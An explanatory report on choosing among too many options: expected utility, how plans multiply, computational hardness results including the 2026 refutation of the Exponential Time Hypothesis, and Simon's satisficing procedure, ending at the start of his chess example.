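# Satisficing and optimisation when there are too many options to compare

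## Expected utility, plans and the number of options

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, usually a person but sometimes a firm or a government, should choose among options when it is unsure of their results. The standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, roughly the one with the best results on average. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American economist and political scientist Herbert Simon proposed a less demanding rule, which he later called satisficing, in which the agent searches through the options and takes the first that is good enough. The choice between these rules matters most when the agent has more options than it could ever compare, which is nearly always the case when it has to choose a long sequence of actions.

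### Expected utility

An option is anything the agent could choose: a single act, a sequence of acts or a plan. A state is a way the world might be, over which the agent has no control. Option and state together settle the outcome, meaning whatever happens that the agent cares about. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To find the expected utility of an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

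EU(option) = Σ probability(state) × utility(outcome of the option in that state)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. Suppose the walker assigns a utility of 10 to a dry stroll with free hands, 0 to a soaking, and 7 to a stroll with the umbrella, whatever the weather. If the chance of rain is 40%, going without the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so taking it is better. If the chance of rain is 20%, going without has an expected utility of 8, so leaving it at home is better. The two options have equal expected utility when the chance of rain is 30%.

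Frank Ramsey suggested a way to measure utilities in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed it in 1944. Suppose a person would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than to Bangkok, and to Bangkok than to Amsterdam. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. The person is then offered a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as the prizes, and the odds are varied until they have no preference between the two. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75. The zero and the unit are conventions, like those of a thermometer, but the relative spacing between the outcomes reflects the person's preferences.

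Von Neumann and Morgenstern also proved a theorem that gives the rule much of its authority. If a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy four conditions, the person chooses as if maximising expected utility. Completeness means that, given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a person who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, also likes C at least as much as A. The other two conditions, continuity and independence, concern how preferences respond to mixing lotteries together. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage extended the result to choices where the probabilities are not given, which include most choices outside games of chance. In Savage's version, one can infer both the probabilities and the utilities from the agent's preferences.

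To apply the rule, an agent needs a complete list of its options, a probability for every outcome of every option, and an ordering of all the outcomes from worst to best. Simon called these demands severe. He pointed out that the agent must be able to specify the exact nature of each outcome in advance, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences. Even some people who accept the other demands dispute the need for a complete ordering. It is far from obvious, for example, that anyone must be able to rank teaching two more people to read against two more people living to sixty. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires such a ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual fallback, which is that an agent may leave gaps in its preferences if it could fill them without contradiction.

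An agent who satisfies Savage's axioms must also have already worked out everything that follows logically from what it knows. Savage raised this difficulty himself in a 1967 passage, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reproduces. A person asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wondered whether the theory could include the cost of thinking. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but said that he could not prove it.

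### How plans multiply

None of this is a problem for the walker with the umbrella, who has two options and two states to consider, but comparing options becomes difficult when one choice leads to another.

With b acts available at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. A traveller who picks one of three towns each day for twenty days has 3^20 itineraries, about 3.5 billion. Looking at them all, at one per second, would take about 110 years.

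A fixed sequence of acts is a poor plan because the agent can't adjust it in light of what it learns along the way. A contingent plan specifies what to do after every possible series of observations, and there are far more plans of this kind. Suppose a doctor prescribes one of two drugs, sees whether the patient improves, and prescribes again, for five rounds in all. The first round has one decision point. The second has two, one for a patient who improved and one for a patient who did not. The remaining rounds have four, eight and sixteen, which makes 31 in total. A plan has to name a drug at each of them, so there are 2^31 plans, or about 2.1 billion. In general, with b possible acts and k possible observations in each of d rounds, there are (k^d − 1)/(k − 1) decision points, and the number of plans is b raised to that power.

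| Rounds | Fixed sequences | Decision points | Contingent plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 128 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | about 2.1 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,023 | 2^1023, about 9 × 10^307 |

Even when there are a huge number of plans, an agent may be able to find the best one without looking at each in turn. The doctor could start from the last round, find the better drug for every medical history that might have led there, and work back to the beginning. If a history includes the drugs given as well as the patient's responses, ten rounds produce 349,525 situations in which the doctor might have to choose. A computer can work through that many quickly, assuming that somebody has supplied the probabilities. But each extra round multiplies the histories by four, and fifty rounds produce about 4 × 10^29 situations. Working backwards lets the agent handle more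 rounds than comparing whole plans would, but it too becomes impractical as rounds are added, unless the problem has some structure that lets the agent treat many histories as one.

Chess shows how many options there can be in a problem that people really face. Simon experimented with two middle-game positions and estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be played in about 10^24 legal ways, or about thirty-two options per move. The estimate is rough, but even if it were a thousand times too high, a player still couldn't compare all the sequences. Simon also found that a player looking only for a clearly winning line could manage by examining fewer than 100 variations. For whole games, the usual figure is 10^120, which Claude Shannon published in 1950. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) compare it with the number of atoms in the universe,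 which is smaller.

A chess player has to stop the analysis somewhere. In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, the economist Peter Hammond (2026) observes that even the strongest chess programs fully analyse only a small proportion of the ways a game could continue. A sudoku has a perfect solution that the solver can expect to find. Hammond argues that typical decisions are unlike such puzzles, and are very often far too hard for anyone to fully maximise expected utility.

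### Risk, ambiguity, uncertainty and intractability

A chess player knows the rules, sees the whole board and faces no chance events, but lacks the computing power to work out the best move. Other agents have enough computing power but lack the information they need for the calculation. Artinger and colleagues distinguish these cases by what the agent knows when choosing.

| Situation | Options, states and outcomes | Probabilities | Example |
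|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | The agent can list them all | The agent knows them | A bet at roulette |
| Ambiguity | The agent can list them all | The agent does not know them | A bet on the colour of a ball from an urn of undisclosed contents |
| Uncertainty | The agent cannot list them all | The agent cannot assign them to what is missing from the list | Deepening a village well |

Hammond takes the example of the well from work by Deepak Lal in 1972. An agency deciding whether to deepen a village well starts with the price of drilling and perhaps of a stronger pump. It should then consider how more water will affect local prices and wages. Next, someone notices that a deeper well may lower the water table, possibly under the neighbouring villages too, depending on an aquifer nobody has measured. The agency can now also consider paying for a geological survey first, an option that was not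 on its original list. The agency could not have been sure at any stage that it had found every relevant consequence and option.

Intractability has no row in the table because an agent can face it even when they know everything the first row requires. Computer scientists call a class of problems intractable if no algorithm solves it in a time bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem. In practice, the work grows very quickly as the problems get bigger. Scheduling and route planning are standard examples. A dispatcher may know every address and every distance and still have no practical way to find the shortest route.

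Outside this scheme, writers use the terms inconsistently. Economists often use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" for the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following a distinction that Frank Knight drew in 1921, calls a choice one "under uncertainty" when the agent has to supply probabilities from its own beliefs. A mountaineer wondering about the weather on the summit is uncertain in this sense, but can still list what might happen. The stronger sense, which is the useful one here, applies when the options, outcomes or probabilities cannot all be listed in advance. Artinger and colleagues insist on the difference because they think it determines which rule is rational. In their view, satisficing is usually inferior under risk, but under uncertainty or intractability it can do better than elaborate attempts to optimise.

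### Savage's small worlds

Savage's theory treats a whole chain of decisions as a single choice of a plan, made once and for all, an attitude he summed up in the proverb "look before you leap". Taken to the limit, the proverb would require a person to survey every possible policy for the rest of their life and choose one today, which Savage called "utterly ridiculous". He confined the theory to what he called small worlds, decision problems that somebody has cut down enough for a person to survey every plan.

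The economist Ken Binmore (2017) gives a reason for the restriction in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Savage's axioms require an agent's choices to be consistent with one another, but they do not make its probabilities accurate. On Binmore's reading, consistency is valuable because of the process by which an agent reaches it. The agent imagines what it would believe if it learned various things, notices where these beliefs conflict, and revises its gut feelings until they are consistent. Savage did this himself in Paris, when he found that his answers to some gambles posed by the French economist Maurice Allais broke his own axioms, and changed them. But an agent can finish this process only if it can consider everything it might later learn. In a large world it cannot, so an event it never examined properly, such as the credit crunch of 2007–2008, may give it good reason to start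 again instead of updating its existing probabilities.

Binmore objects that later Bayesians (followers of Savage's approach, named after Bayes' rule for revising probabilities) dropped the restriction and treated the theory as the rational way to make any decision. He does not object to using it as a modelling tool, and thinks it is arguably as good as any other available.

A world can be too large because the agent cannot list all the possible states and acts, or because the agent has the list but cannot get through it. Chess is too large only in the second way. Binmore remarks that a game is a small world almost by definition, presumably because its rules fix everything that can happen. Yet Savage gave chess, along with planning a picnic, as an example of a task beyond human power. Artinger and colleagues treat the picnic as a case of uncertainty, since unforeseeable things can happen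 at one, but Savage was concerned with the size of the task. He thought the principle unworkable there even after the states and acts had been cut to the narrowest reasonable limits.

Savage also admitted that he had no general criterion for choosing a small world, and believed that the choice might always be a matter of judgement and experience. This leaves the theory incomplete, because an agent must decide which options and possibilities to leave out before it can maximise anything, and it must make that decision by some other means.

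### Bounded rationality

In 1955 Simon described the task as replacing the "global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually possess. Economic man is the textbook figure who knows all the options, foresees all the consequences and can do the calculations. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, though he allowed that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. In 1957 he named his alternative bounded rationality, meaning rational choice by an agent with limited information, time and computing power. He considered these limits part of the problem itself, just as a runner's top speed limits where the runner can get to, so a person who chooses sensibly within them has not made a mistake.

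Having too many options to compare does not by itself mean that an agent should satisfice. Hammond would still have the agent maximise expected utility, but over a simplified problem. His agent cuts the decision tree short, puts its own estimate of value on each branch where it made a cut, maximises expected utility over what remains, and improves the model before the next decision. Simon would have the agent search until it finds an option that is good enough. Others would have it learn by trial and error or repeat what worked in a similar case. This leaves open what should replace maximisation when an agent cannot carry it out, and how anyone could tell that the replacement was a good one without knowing what the best option would have been.

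## Why the best plan often cannot be computed

The usual argument that an agent cannot maximise expected utility has three premises:

- The agent has too many options to list.
- No method finds the best option without listing them.
- The agent has limited time.

The agent therefore cannot work out which option is best, though it might still choose it by luck. Nobody disputes that time is limited, and the number of possible plans or chess games shows how easily a list of options can become too long. The argument's weak point is its claim that there are no shortcuts, which is false in general. Anyone who uses the argument has to defend that claim for the particular kind of problem they have in mind.

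### Finding the best option without a list

Suppose a driver wants to cross a city with a grid of streets, travelling twenty blocks east and twenty blocks south without ever going north or west. There are about 138 billion routes, and traffic makes some faster than others. To find the fastest, the driver can work outwards from the start and record the shortest time needed to reach each junction. A car can enter a junction only from the north or the west, so the driver takes the times recorded at those two neighbouring junctions, adds the time for each connecting street, and keeps the smaller total. This method finds the shortest time to the destination after 400 comparisons.

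Computer scientists call this method dynamic programming. It works because the fastest route through a junction must begin with the fastest route to that junction. The driver can ignore every slower way of getting there, and so rule out billions of complete routes without examining them. The doctor who works backwards from the last round of treatment uses the same method.

Some problems have too many options to compare but are still easy to solve. A mechanic with thirty cars to repair could take them in about 2.7 × 10^32 different orders. Doing the repairs from quickest to slowest minimises the customers' total waiting time. In any other order, some longer repair comes immediately before a shorter one, and swapping the two lowers the total.

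A problem can have far too many options to list and still have an efficient algorithm, as the driver's and the mechanic's problems do. Artinger and colleagues don't make this distinction. They call a problem intractable when it has so many options or states that neither mind nor machine can identify the best, and add that this means no efficient algorithm exists.

The best plan can sometimes be computed even when there are too many plans to compare one by one. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest tour that visits every city on a list once and returns to the start. There are about 3 × 10^62 possible tours of fifty cities and about 2 × 10^2564 of 1,000 cities. *Leveraging Structural Constraints for Diffusion-based Neural TSP Solvers* (2026) reports that a free program called Concorde solves a 1,000-city problem in around ten minutes on a laptop.

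Concorde proves that its tour is the shortest, and *Understanding Human-like Solutions in Combinatorial Optimization via Learning and Search* (2026) describes how. Each pair of cities has a variable, which is 1 if the tour goes directly between them and 0 if it does not. The program starts with an easier problem, in which the variables can also be fractions. The solution is usually not a real tour, since it may use half of a road or consist of several loops. But every real tour is also allowed in the easier problem, so no real tour can be shorter than this solution. The program then adds constraints that exclude the faulty solution without excluding any real tour, and solves the problem again, which gives a better lower limit on the length. When this stops helping, it picks a road and splits the problem in two, with the road included in one half and excluded from the other. If the lower limit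 for one half is greater than the length of a tour it has already found, it can discard that half.

The largest problem on the University of Waterloo's *Optimal Tours* list has 85,900 locations and came from the design of computer chips at Bell Laboratories. The university dates its solution, by the Concorde program, to 2005–06. The largest solved problem on a road map is a tour of 81,998 bars in South Korea. According to the university's *korea81998 Computation* page, a tour of 49,687 British pubs, finished in 2018, took the equivalent of 250 years on a single processor core, while a larger tour of 57,912 Dutch monuments, finished in 2021, took 97 years. Better methods may explain part of the difference, but the number of stops is evidently a poor guide to the work involved, and the number of possible tours is an even poorer one.

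### Which problems are hard

Whether a problem is intractable depends on how quickly the work of solving it grows as the problem gets larger, not on the number of options alone. If the work grows as a polynomial, such as the cube of the number of cities, doubling the number of cities multiplies the work by eight. If it grows exponentially, each additional city multiplies the work by some factor, and there is soon too much even for a very fast computer.

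The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those where a "yes" answer comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, it may be hard to find a tour of a set of cities that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, but anyone who is given one can check it by adding up the distances. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Researchers prove that a problem is NP-hard by showing how to translate a known NP-hard problem into it. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, as are thousands of others. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, though most computer scientists believe that they are. A proof that a problem is NP-hard therefore shows that it is intractable only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

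For example, a shopper with a fixed budget may want the affordable basket of goods with the highest total utility. If the goods are divisible, like flour or petrol, the shopper can buy whatever gives the most utility per dollar until the money runs out. This rule can fail when goods are indivisible. Suppose the budget is $10, one item costs $6 and has a utility of 9, and two others cost $5 each and have a utility of 7 each. The $6 item gives the most utility per dollar, but buying it leaves too little for anything else. The best basket contains the other two items, with a total utility of 14.

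This is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker with a weight limit decides what to pack, with prices in place of weights. That problem is NP-hard, so the consumer's problem is too. Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite and David Schmeidler drew this conclusion in *The Complexity of the Consumer Problem*, and doubted that people could solve the problem optimally. They suggested that households might instead copy one another or divide their spending into separate mental accounts.

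This result seldom prevents a computer from finding the best basket for a shopper. If there are fifty goods and a budget of $200, with all prices in whole dollars, the computer can fill in a table of 10,000 entries showing the best basket for every smaller budget and every shorter list of goods, and read the answer from the last entry. Each extra digit in the prices and the budget makes the table ten times as large, so it becomes impractical only when they have many digits, which is rare in shopping.

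The problem is harder when goods are worth more together than apart, like a printer and its ink. The value of each purchase then depends on the rest of the basket, so the table no longer works. In the extreme case, every good costs a dollar and only certain pairs are worth anything, so the consumer has to look for a large group of goods in which every pair is worth something. Finding a large group of this kind, called a clique, is NP-hard even though all the numbers are small. Liu (2026) mentions two related findings in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*. Echenique and colleagues (2011) showed that a complicated utility function can make the consumer's problem hard. Camara (2022) studied choices made up of many separate components and found that they are tractable if the total utility is the sum of the utilities of the parts.

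Planning over several rounds can be harder still. Suppose a patient's disease has ten stages, and only the current stage affects what happens next. If the doctor can see exactly which stage the disease has reached, the earlier history does not matter. Working backwards over fifty rounds then requires a table of 500 entries, one for each stage in each round, which is manageable. If the doctor sees only symptoms, which are an unreliable guide to the stage, the whole history matters, because earlier symptoms and responses are evidence about the present stage. The doctor could replace the history with a probability for each stage, but different histories generally lead to different probabilities, so the number of situations can still multiply with every round.

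Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that this kind of planning, for a limited number of rounds, is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Planning might be harder than finding a tour because a contingent plan may have so many branches that just writing it down takes exponential time, whereas a proposed tour is short and easy to check.

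One result about chess relies on no unproved assumption. Ordinary chess has a fixed size, so the question of how the work grows applies only to a generalised version. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein generalised the game to an n-by-n board with correspondingly more pieces. They proved that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that some problems in this class lie outside P, so no polynomial-time algorithm for generalised chess exists. However, this version has no fifty-move rule, so a game can go on for an exponentially long time. The theorem also does not apply to the ordinary board, where the evidence of difficulty is that nobody has computed perfect play from the opening position.

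A problem can be hard even with very few options. Liu considers an agent who has a small, fixed set of acts and states and receives a signal before choosing. For instance, a regulator sees the result of a drug-safety test and knows exactly how the test works, but has no table of how probable each result is if the drug is safe and if it is not. Liu proves that if one act is best in every state, the agent can ignore the signal and choose that act, but that otherwise, under a standard assumption, no polynomial-time method always selects the act with the highest expected utility.

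The proof uses the probability at which the agent should switch from one act to another, which was a 30% chance of rain for the walker with the umbrella. Liu takes a logical formula and constructs a signal that leaves the probability just above this switching point if more than half of the settings of the formula's variables make it true, and below it otherwise. An agent that always chose correctly would therefore reveal whether more than half of the settings make the formula true. That problem is in the class PP and is at least as hard as any problem in NP. The construction needs only two possible signals, so the difficulty comes from working out what a signal means.

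| Problem | Hardness | Intractable if |
|---|---|---|
| Buying indivisible goods on a budget | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Planning for a limited number of rounds with partial observation | PSPACE-complete | P ≠ PSPACE |
| Choosing the best act after a signal | PP-hard | P ≠ PP |
| Chess on an n-by-n board | EXPTIME-complete | No assumption needed |

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Three of these results depend on conjectures, and in October 2026 a well-known conjecture about computational hardness, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic problem whose input is a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". The task is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition holds. With n variables, there are 2^n possible settings. The hypothesis was that, for some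 constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. If this were true, a better algorithm might reduce c, but its running time would still grow exponentially. A stronger version, known as SETH, implied that as the conditions got longer, the running time of the best possible algorithms would approach 2^n steps.

OpenAI refuted both, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on the blog Computational Complexity. Its algorithm takes 2^(n log log n / √(log n)) steps, ignoring constants and a polynomial factor, and the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, which one of the company's internal models found. Both companies produced computer-checked proofs. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had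 an 18-page elementary proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many existing algorithms were close to the best possible. Fortnow gives the example of searching a network of n people for a clique, a group of k people who all know one another. The obvious method tries every group of size k, which takes roughly n^k steps. If the hypothesis had been true, no algorithm could have reduced the exponent k by much. SETH similarly supported the view that certain comparisons between all pairs in a large collection of n items need almost n² steps.

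These lower bounds are no longer proven. Many may still be true, but others are false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists Vertex Cover and Independent Set, two standard network problems, among those that now have subexponential algorithms. The paper reports no such improvement for problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network.

Some researchers are re-deriving the lost bounds from other assumptions. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, recovers several from the assumption that finding small cliques is hard. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use a weaker hypothesis from 1990, which the new algorithms do not contradict, and find that many bounds still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. For tours of n points on a flat map, the old hypothesis ruled out any algorithm whose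 exponent grew more slowly than √n. The weaker one rules out any whose exponent grows like n^0.49, or like n to any other fixed power below one half.

None of this affects the hardness results for shopping, planning or signals. Researchers show that a problem is NP-hard by translating a known NP-hard problem into it, and the translation is valid however quickly 3-SAT can be solved. Concluding that the problem is intractable requires assuming only that P ≠ NP, a weaker claim than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithm's running time still grows far faster than any polynomial. Fortnow points out that it does not even speed up the travelling salesman problem or Subset Sum, a close relative of the knapsack problem, because translating these into 3-SAT creates too many extra variables.

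OpenAI's algorithm has had no practical effect so far. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated how large an input has to be before the algorithm does anything other than try every possibility. For the faster of its two versions, the input must have 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store an input that large.

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, although Anthropic and OpenAI had both proved in November that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Researchers have regarded the algebraic problem as a warm-up since the late 1970s, according to Aaronson in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow says he believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. He also explains that the answer might matter less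 than people expect, because P might equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use, or the two might differ while existing programs solve the problems people care about perfectly well.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

That last possibility is a real objection to the argument from intractability. A hardness theorem, even an unconditional one, is about worst cases. If a problem is intractable, every algorithm is slow on some inputs, but an agent may never meet those inputs. The travelling salesman problem is NP-hard, yet Concorde can solve instances with thousands of cities. Liu acknowledges that many signals may be easy to interpret because of structure in how they arise.

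One reply is that people sometimes create hard cases on purpose. Liu suggests that someone who wants to keep an agent from understanding a signal could make it hard to interpret. A company might do this in a financial disclosure. Chess players do something similar when they steer an opponent into complicated positions. An agent with an adversary has more reason to worry about worst cases than one planning a delivery round.

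I think the objection largely succeeds where there is no adversary. Hardness theorems rule out a method that quickly solves every problem of a given kind, but they don't show that a particular person, firm or computer cannot find the best option in a particular problem. Showing that requires evidence about the problem itself, such as the failure of good algorithms on similar cases.

But the definition of intractability leaves out the agent's deadline. What an agent can compute depends on its deadline and equipment as well as on the problem. A polynomial-time algorithm can be too slow if the polynomial is large, and an exponential one can be fast enough if the problem is small. A company with a large computing budget might wait 18 months for the shortest tour of British pubs, as the researchers did. Someone planning a weekend would have to settle for a tour that might not be the shortest.

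### Settling for nearly the best

An agent that cannot find the best option may still be able to find one almost as good. For the knapsack problem, a computer can find a basket within 1% of the best in polynomial time by rounding the utilities. The same method works for any percentage above zero, though smaller percentages take longer.

Researchers have spent years looking for short routes around nearly two million populated places across the world. In October 2025 Yuichi Nagata found one of about 7.5 million kilometres, which was 44 metres shorter than the previous record from 2021, according to the University of Waterloo. Such a small improvement suggests that the new route is very close to the shortest possible, but doesn't prove it.

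Approximation does not always help, however. Suppose the walker is content with a guaranteed share of the highest expected utility available after each weather forecast. A dry stroll without an umbrella has a utility of 10, a soaking 1, and a stroll with the umbrella 7. A walker who always takes the umbrella gets at least 70% of the highest expected utility without reading the forecast. Liu proves that, if P ≠ NP, no deterministic polynomial-time method can guarantee more than this for every forecast and every way of producing forecasts. Ignoring the forecast and choosing at random, with about a 74% chance of taking the umbrella, raises the guarantee to about 78% on average.

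The walker could instead aim to do well on average across forecasts. Under a stronger assumption, Liu finds that this is also intractable in general if the target is higher than the walker could be sure of reaching without any information. It becomes feasible if the number of possible forecasts is small and the walker accepts a small risk of failure. The walker can then repeatedly simulate the process that produces the forecasts and count how often each forecast appears before rain and before dry weather. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible forecasts.

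So an agent can feasibly approximate the best option in some problems but not in others. Approximation also changes the aim, because an agent that accepts 99% of the best has adopted a standard of what is good enough. To know whether it has met that standard, the agent needs a limit on how good the best option could be. Concorde computes such a limit for tours, but someone choosing a career has nothing comparable. How hard it is to reach a fixed threshold, rather than a percentage of an unknown maximum, is a separate question.

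### Choosing as if one had maximised

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman defended maximisation as a way of predicting behaviour. In a passage that Artinger and colleagues reproduce, he argues that a theory's assumptions are never realistic and need only be "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand". In his best-known example, an expert billiard player makes shots as if calculating the angles with complicated formulas. An observer can predict the shots well by assuming the player does these calculations, although the player does not. Similarly, consumers might choose as if they were maximising expected utility, even though they don't consciously calculate it.

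Hardness theorems limit this defence because they cover unconscious methods as well as conscious ones. Liu, for instance, defines a choice rule simply by which act it selects for each input. If a person quickly found the best option in every case of an NP-hard problem, their brain would be using a fast method for that problem. There is little evidence that brains can do things that no computer can do efficiently. The billiard player is a poor comparison, since the geometry of a shot is easy to compute.

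Friedman could make the weaker claim that people come close enough to the best option for the theory to predict what they do. This is often reasonable, but it has to be tested separately for each kind of choice. Simon partly agreed. In a 1959 passage that Artinger and colleagues quote, he accepted that if an organism is perfectly adapted, its goals and environment are enough to predict its behaviour in equilibrium. But he thought that predicting behaviour in the short run, or in a complex and rapidly changing environment, also requires knowing how the organism adapts.

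Friedman also argued that firms that fail to maximise profits lose money and disappear, so the survivors should behave like maximisers whatever their methods. But competition can select only from the plans that firms have tried. If they have tried a few thousand out of 10^60, the survivor has the best of those, which may be much worse than the best possible plan. An efficient market is also not good evidence that the individuals in it optimise. Artinger and colleagues cite an experiment by Gode and Sunder (1993) in which simulated traders made random offers, subject only to a budget constraint, and the market still allocated goods efficiently.

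Even where Friedman's defence works, it helps only people who want to predict what an agent will do. A dispatcher with forty deliveries to make before noon can't follow advice to choose as if the shortest route were already known, and needs a procedure that finishes in the time available.

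## What satisficing is and what it is not

In this report, satisficing means searching through options and taking the first that meets an aspiration level, the threshold at which an option counts as good enough. It is one procedure that can finish in the time available. Simon described it in 1955 and named it a year later. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, in *Moral Satisficing* (2010), uses the word more broadly for any strategy that ignores some of the information and needs little computation, and other writers apply it to nearly anything that is not optimisation. A person who copies a neighbour satisfices in that wide sense.

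### Simon's procedure

Simon's agent considers only some of the options that are available to it. Each of these has a set of outcomes that might follow. The agent divides outcomes into satisfactory ones, with a payoff of 1, and unsatisfactory ones, with a payoff of 0, and doesn't grade them any more finely. It looks for a group of outcomes that are all satisfactory, and then for an option that can lead only to outcomes in that group. If S′ is the group of satisfactory outcomes and S_a is the set of outcomes that might follow option a, the agent wants an option for which

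S_a ⊆ S′

It examines the options one at a time and takes the first that passes.

Suppose a guest has to reach a wedding by three o'clock, and any arrival before then is satisfactory. There are dozens of ways to get there, but the guest thinks only of the trains. One train is due at 2.50 but sometimes runs half an hour late, so the guest rejects it. The train before it is due at 1.50 and has never been more than forty minutes late, so the guest buys a ticket for that one. The guest has not worked out the probability of any delay or checked whether a coach would be cheaper.

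At the start, an agent may know almost nothing about which options lead to which outcomes. Learning this takes effort, and the procedure limits how much the agent has to learn. The guest needs details only for trains that might arrive before three.

Taken literally, the procedure is extremely cautious, because it rules out any option with even one unsatisfactory possible outcome, however unlikely that outcome is. Any train might break down, so the guest can choose one only by treating a breakdown as impossible or by accepting some level of risk as good enough. The second approach brings probabilities back into the decision.

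### Options with several attributes

People often want several things that they cannot measure on one scale. In Simon's example, someone compares two jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige. A maximiser has to decide how much salary a better climate is worth. Simon's agent instead sets a separate threshold for each attribute and accepts an option only if it meets them all. An outcome with payoffs V_1 to V_n on n attributes is satisfactory when V_i ≥ k_i for every i, where k_i is the threshold for attribute i.

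Suppose a job seeker wants at least $60,000 a year and a commute of no more than forty minutes. The first job pays $95,000 but has a forty-five-minute commute, so the job seeker rejects it. The second pays $62,000 and has a thirty-five-minute commute, so the job seeker takes it. The job seeker never has to decide how many dollars a minute of commuting is worth.

Many people would gladly travel ten more minutes for another $33,000, but separate thresholds rule out that trade. The job seeker may also miss a third job that pays $70,000 with a twenty-minute commute, which is better than the second in both respects. Separate thresholds suit an agent that can't say how it would trade one attribute for another, but they prevent an agent that can say from making trades it would prefer.

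Simon used the same device for two other problems. When a group decides, each V_i can be the payoff to one member, and the group looks for a plan that every member can accept. When an agent is unsure what an option will lead to, each V_i can be the payoff in one possible outcome. If the thresholds are then all equal, an option that meets them guarantees a minimum payoff whichever outcome occurs.

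### When no option is good enough, or many are

Giarlotta and Petralia (2024), in *Simon's bounded rationality*, credit the 1955 paper with the first formal choice procedure for an agent of this kind. They also note that the procedure, as described so far, does not guarantee that a solution exists or is unique. The agent finds nothing if the threshold is too high, while a low threshold lets many options pass, so the choice depends on the order in which the agent examines them. Simon acknowledged that no theory predicted this order, except where the environment sets it, as when offers for a house arrive one by one.

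His remedy applies to an agent that faces a series of similar choices. The agent's threshold rises when it finds satisfactory options easily and falls when it has difficulty finding them. Suppose a tenant moves every year, and the five flats on the market would score 40, 55, 62, 70 and 81 out of 100. With a threshold of 50, four flats are good enough. If the threshold rises by 10 after each success and falls by 10 after each failure, three flats pass the next year, then two, and then only the best. At 90 none passes, so the threshold falls back to 80. A tenant who began with a threshold of 100 would reach the same flat once the threshold had fallen to 80.

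Simon claimed only that such changes would "tend" to produce a solution and make it nearly unique, and he called the principle vague. The principle works well for the tenant because the flats stay the same and the steps are small. If the threshold fell from 90 to 60 in one step, three flats would pass. Giarlotta and Petralia suggest that a house seller will raise the acceptable price after several bids that fall just short of it. That seems to reverse Simon's principle, since the seller has still not found a buyer. Simon left the exact rule open, and later researchers have proposed several.

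An agent that keeps lowering its threshold is guaranteed to find a good enough option, but only because it is prepared to accept anything. Some thresholds also cannot fall. A hiker who needs two litres of water a day gains nothing by deciding that one will do. The alternative is to keep the threshold and consider more of the available options. The hiker can stop checking the streams on the map and ask at a farmhouse. Simon thought that agents differ in how they combine the two responses, and he called an agent more persistent the more it relies on widening its search. An agent can also consider fewer options when good ones are easy to find.

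He had some informal evidence that people widen the search. He gave students and friends a problem, devised by the economist Franco Modigliani, about running a hot-dog stand. The result depended heavily on an event that nobody could predict, and one of the permitted options would lead to either a very large profit or ruin. People were extremely reluctant to keep to the permitted options and tried to invent new ones that depended less on the event. This would count as cheating in a textbook exercise, but it is often the most sensible way to handle a real decision.

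### The chess player

Simon's main example is a chess player in the middle of a game. White is about to make move twenty, and the outcomes are the positions the game might reach by move thirty. Some are clearly won for White, and these form the initial group of satisfactory outcomes.

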